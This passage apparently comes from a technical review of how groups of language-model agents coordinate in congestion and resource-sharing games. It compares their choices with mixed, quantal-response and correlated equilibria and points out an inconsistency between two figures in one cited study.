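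Two of the study's figures also can't describe the same runs. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to use the resource, so if overloads occur in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the study places 19 of 20 large-model agents in a category of 42 agents that took part in overloads in only 20.6% of rounds on average. Even if the other 23 agents in that category never took part in an overload, the category's average would be higher than 20.6%.

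Coin flips are a fair benchmark for safety, but they don't represent how self-interested agents would play. The agents were trying to win as many rounds as possible, under the same payoff rule as in Johnson's study. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each of the four agents uses the resource with probability 0.65, and the system is overloaded 57% of the time. The smaller models were close to this rate, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it. There are also pure equilibria with two users and no overload, and others with three users and an overload every round, so the overload rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the agents departed from equilibrium.

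Other evidence doesn't support a general rule that larger models do worse. Sinishaw and colleagues told copies of 13 models that their partners ran the same model, then had them play once without communicating. Among the 11 open-weight models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, size didn't predict success. Several did well in games where players had to make the same choice but came close to the worst possible score in games where they had to make different choices. The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did best overall.

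GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices, on a scale where 0 is the Nash benchmark and 1 is the best joint outcome. Copies that receive identical prompts can't reliably choose differently, so something must have set them apart, most likely their labels as Player 1 and Player 2, which a capable model could use to assign roles. If so, greater capability helps when the prompt contains a usable difference. Without one, predicting the other agents may not help, because an agent that predicts its own copy faces the same unresolved choice, as *Theory of Scene* (2026) observes.

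### Consequences for mixed equilibria and QRE

In a mixed equilibrium, agents use the right probabilities and draw independently. The two-server experiment lets us check these conditions separately. When all nine agents had the same fixed prompt, Ezaki and colleagues could predict the average number of completed jobs by treating the choices as independent draws from measured probabilities. Where choices varied at all, the typical error was only 0.056 jobs. Assuming independence was thus accurate enough to predict averages, but most models chose A with a probability near 1 instead of the equilibrium's 0.81.

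Allowing for errors, as QRE does, doesn't solve this problem. If all agents chose A with probability above 0.81, B would offer the better chance of success, so under QRE they would choose B more than half the time, which is a contradiction. If they chose A less often than that, A would be the better option and they would choose it more than half the time. Every symmetric QRE in this game therefore has agents choosing A between 50% and 81% of the time, whatever their precision λ. Haiku, Sol and Opus chose A more often than this, and Gemini chose it less often. Only Luna's result with the short status report fell within the range.

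The two-road agents depart from QRE even more clearly. For identical agents, QRE predicts an even split at any precision, but under the warning about 96% chose the slower road, day after day. QRE doesn't describe such consistent choice of the worse option. In their two-road study, Ezaki and colleagues also simulated agents that learn from experience and choose by a logit rule. Publishing travel times increased crowding among the simulated agents but reduced it among the GPT agents. The simulated agents couldn't respond to the warning because their rule has no input for a sentence about what others may do.

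The assumption that agents choose independently fails when they share an input that changes from one occasion to the next. The same λ would fit Sol's choices whether the agents shared a number or had different ones, although the groups completed far fewer jobs when they shared a number. The choice frequencies used to estimate λ may also change, since the share of Luna agents choosing A without the success record ranged from 27% to 52% across tests with identical prompts.

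Linked choices can also help a group. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal recommends a choice to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring it if the others follow theirs. One example is a scheduler that picks two of the nine agents at random, sends them to B, and sends the rest to A. The agents then complete eight jobs every time, and each succeeds with probability 8/9, compared with 0.81 in the mixed equilibrium. The links in these experiments instead made agents choose alike. When a shared number sent most of Sol's agents to the small server, any one of them would have done better by switching to A.
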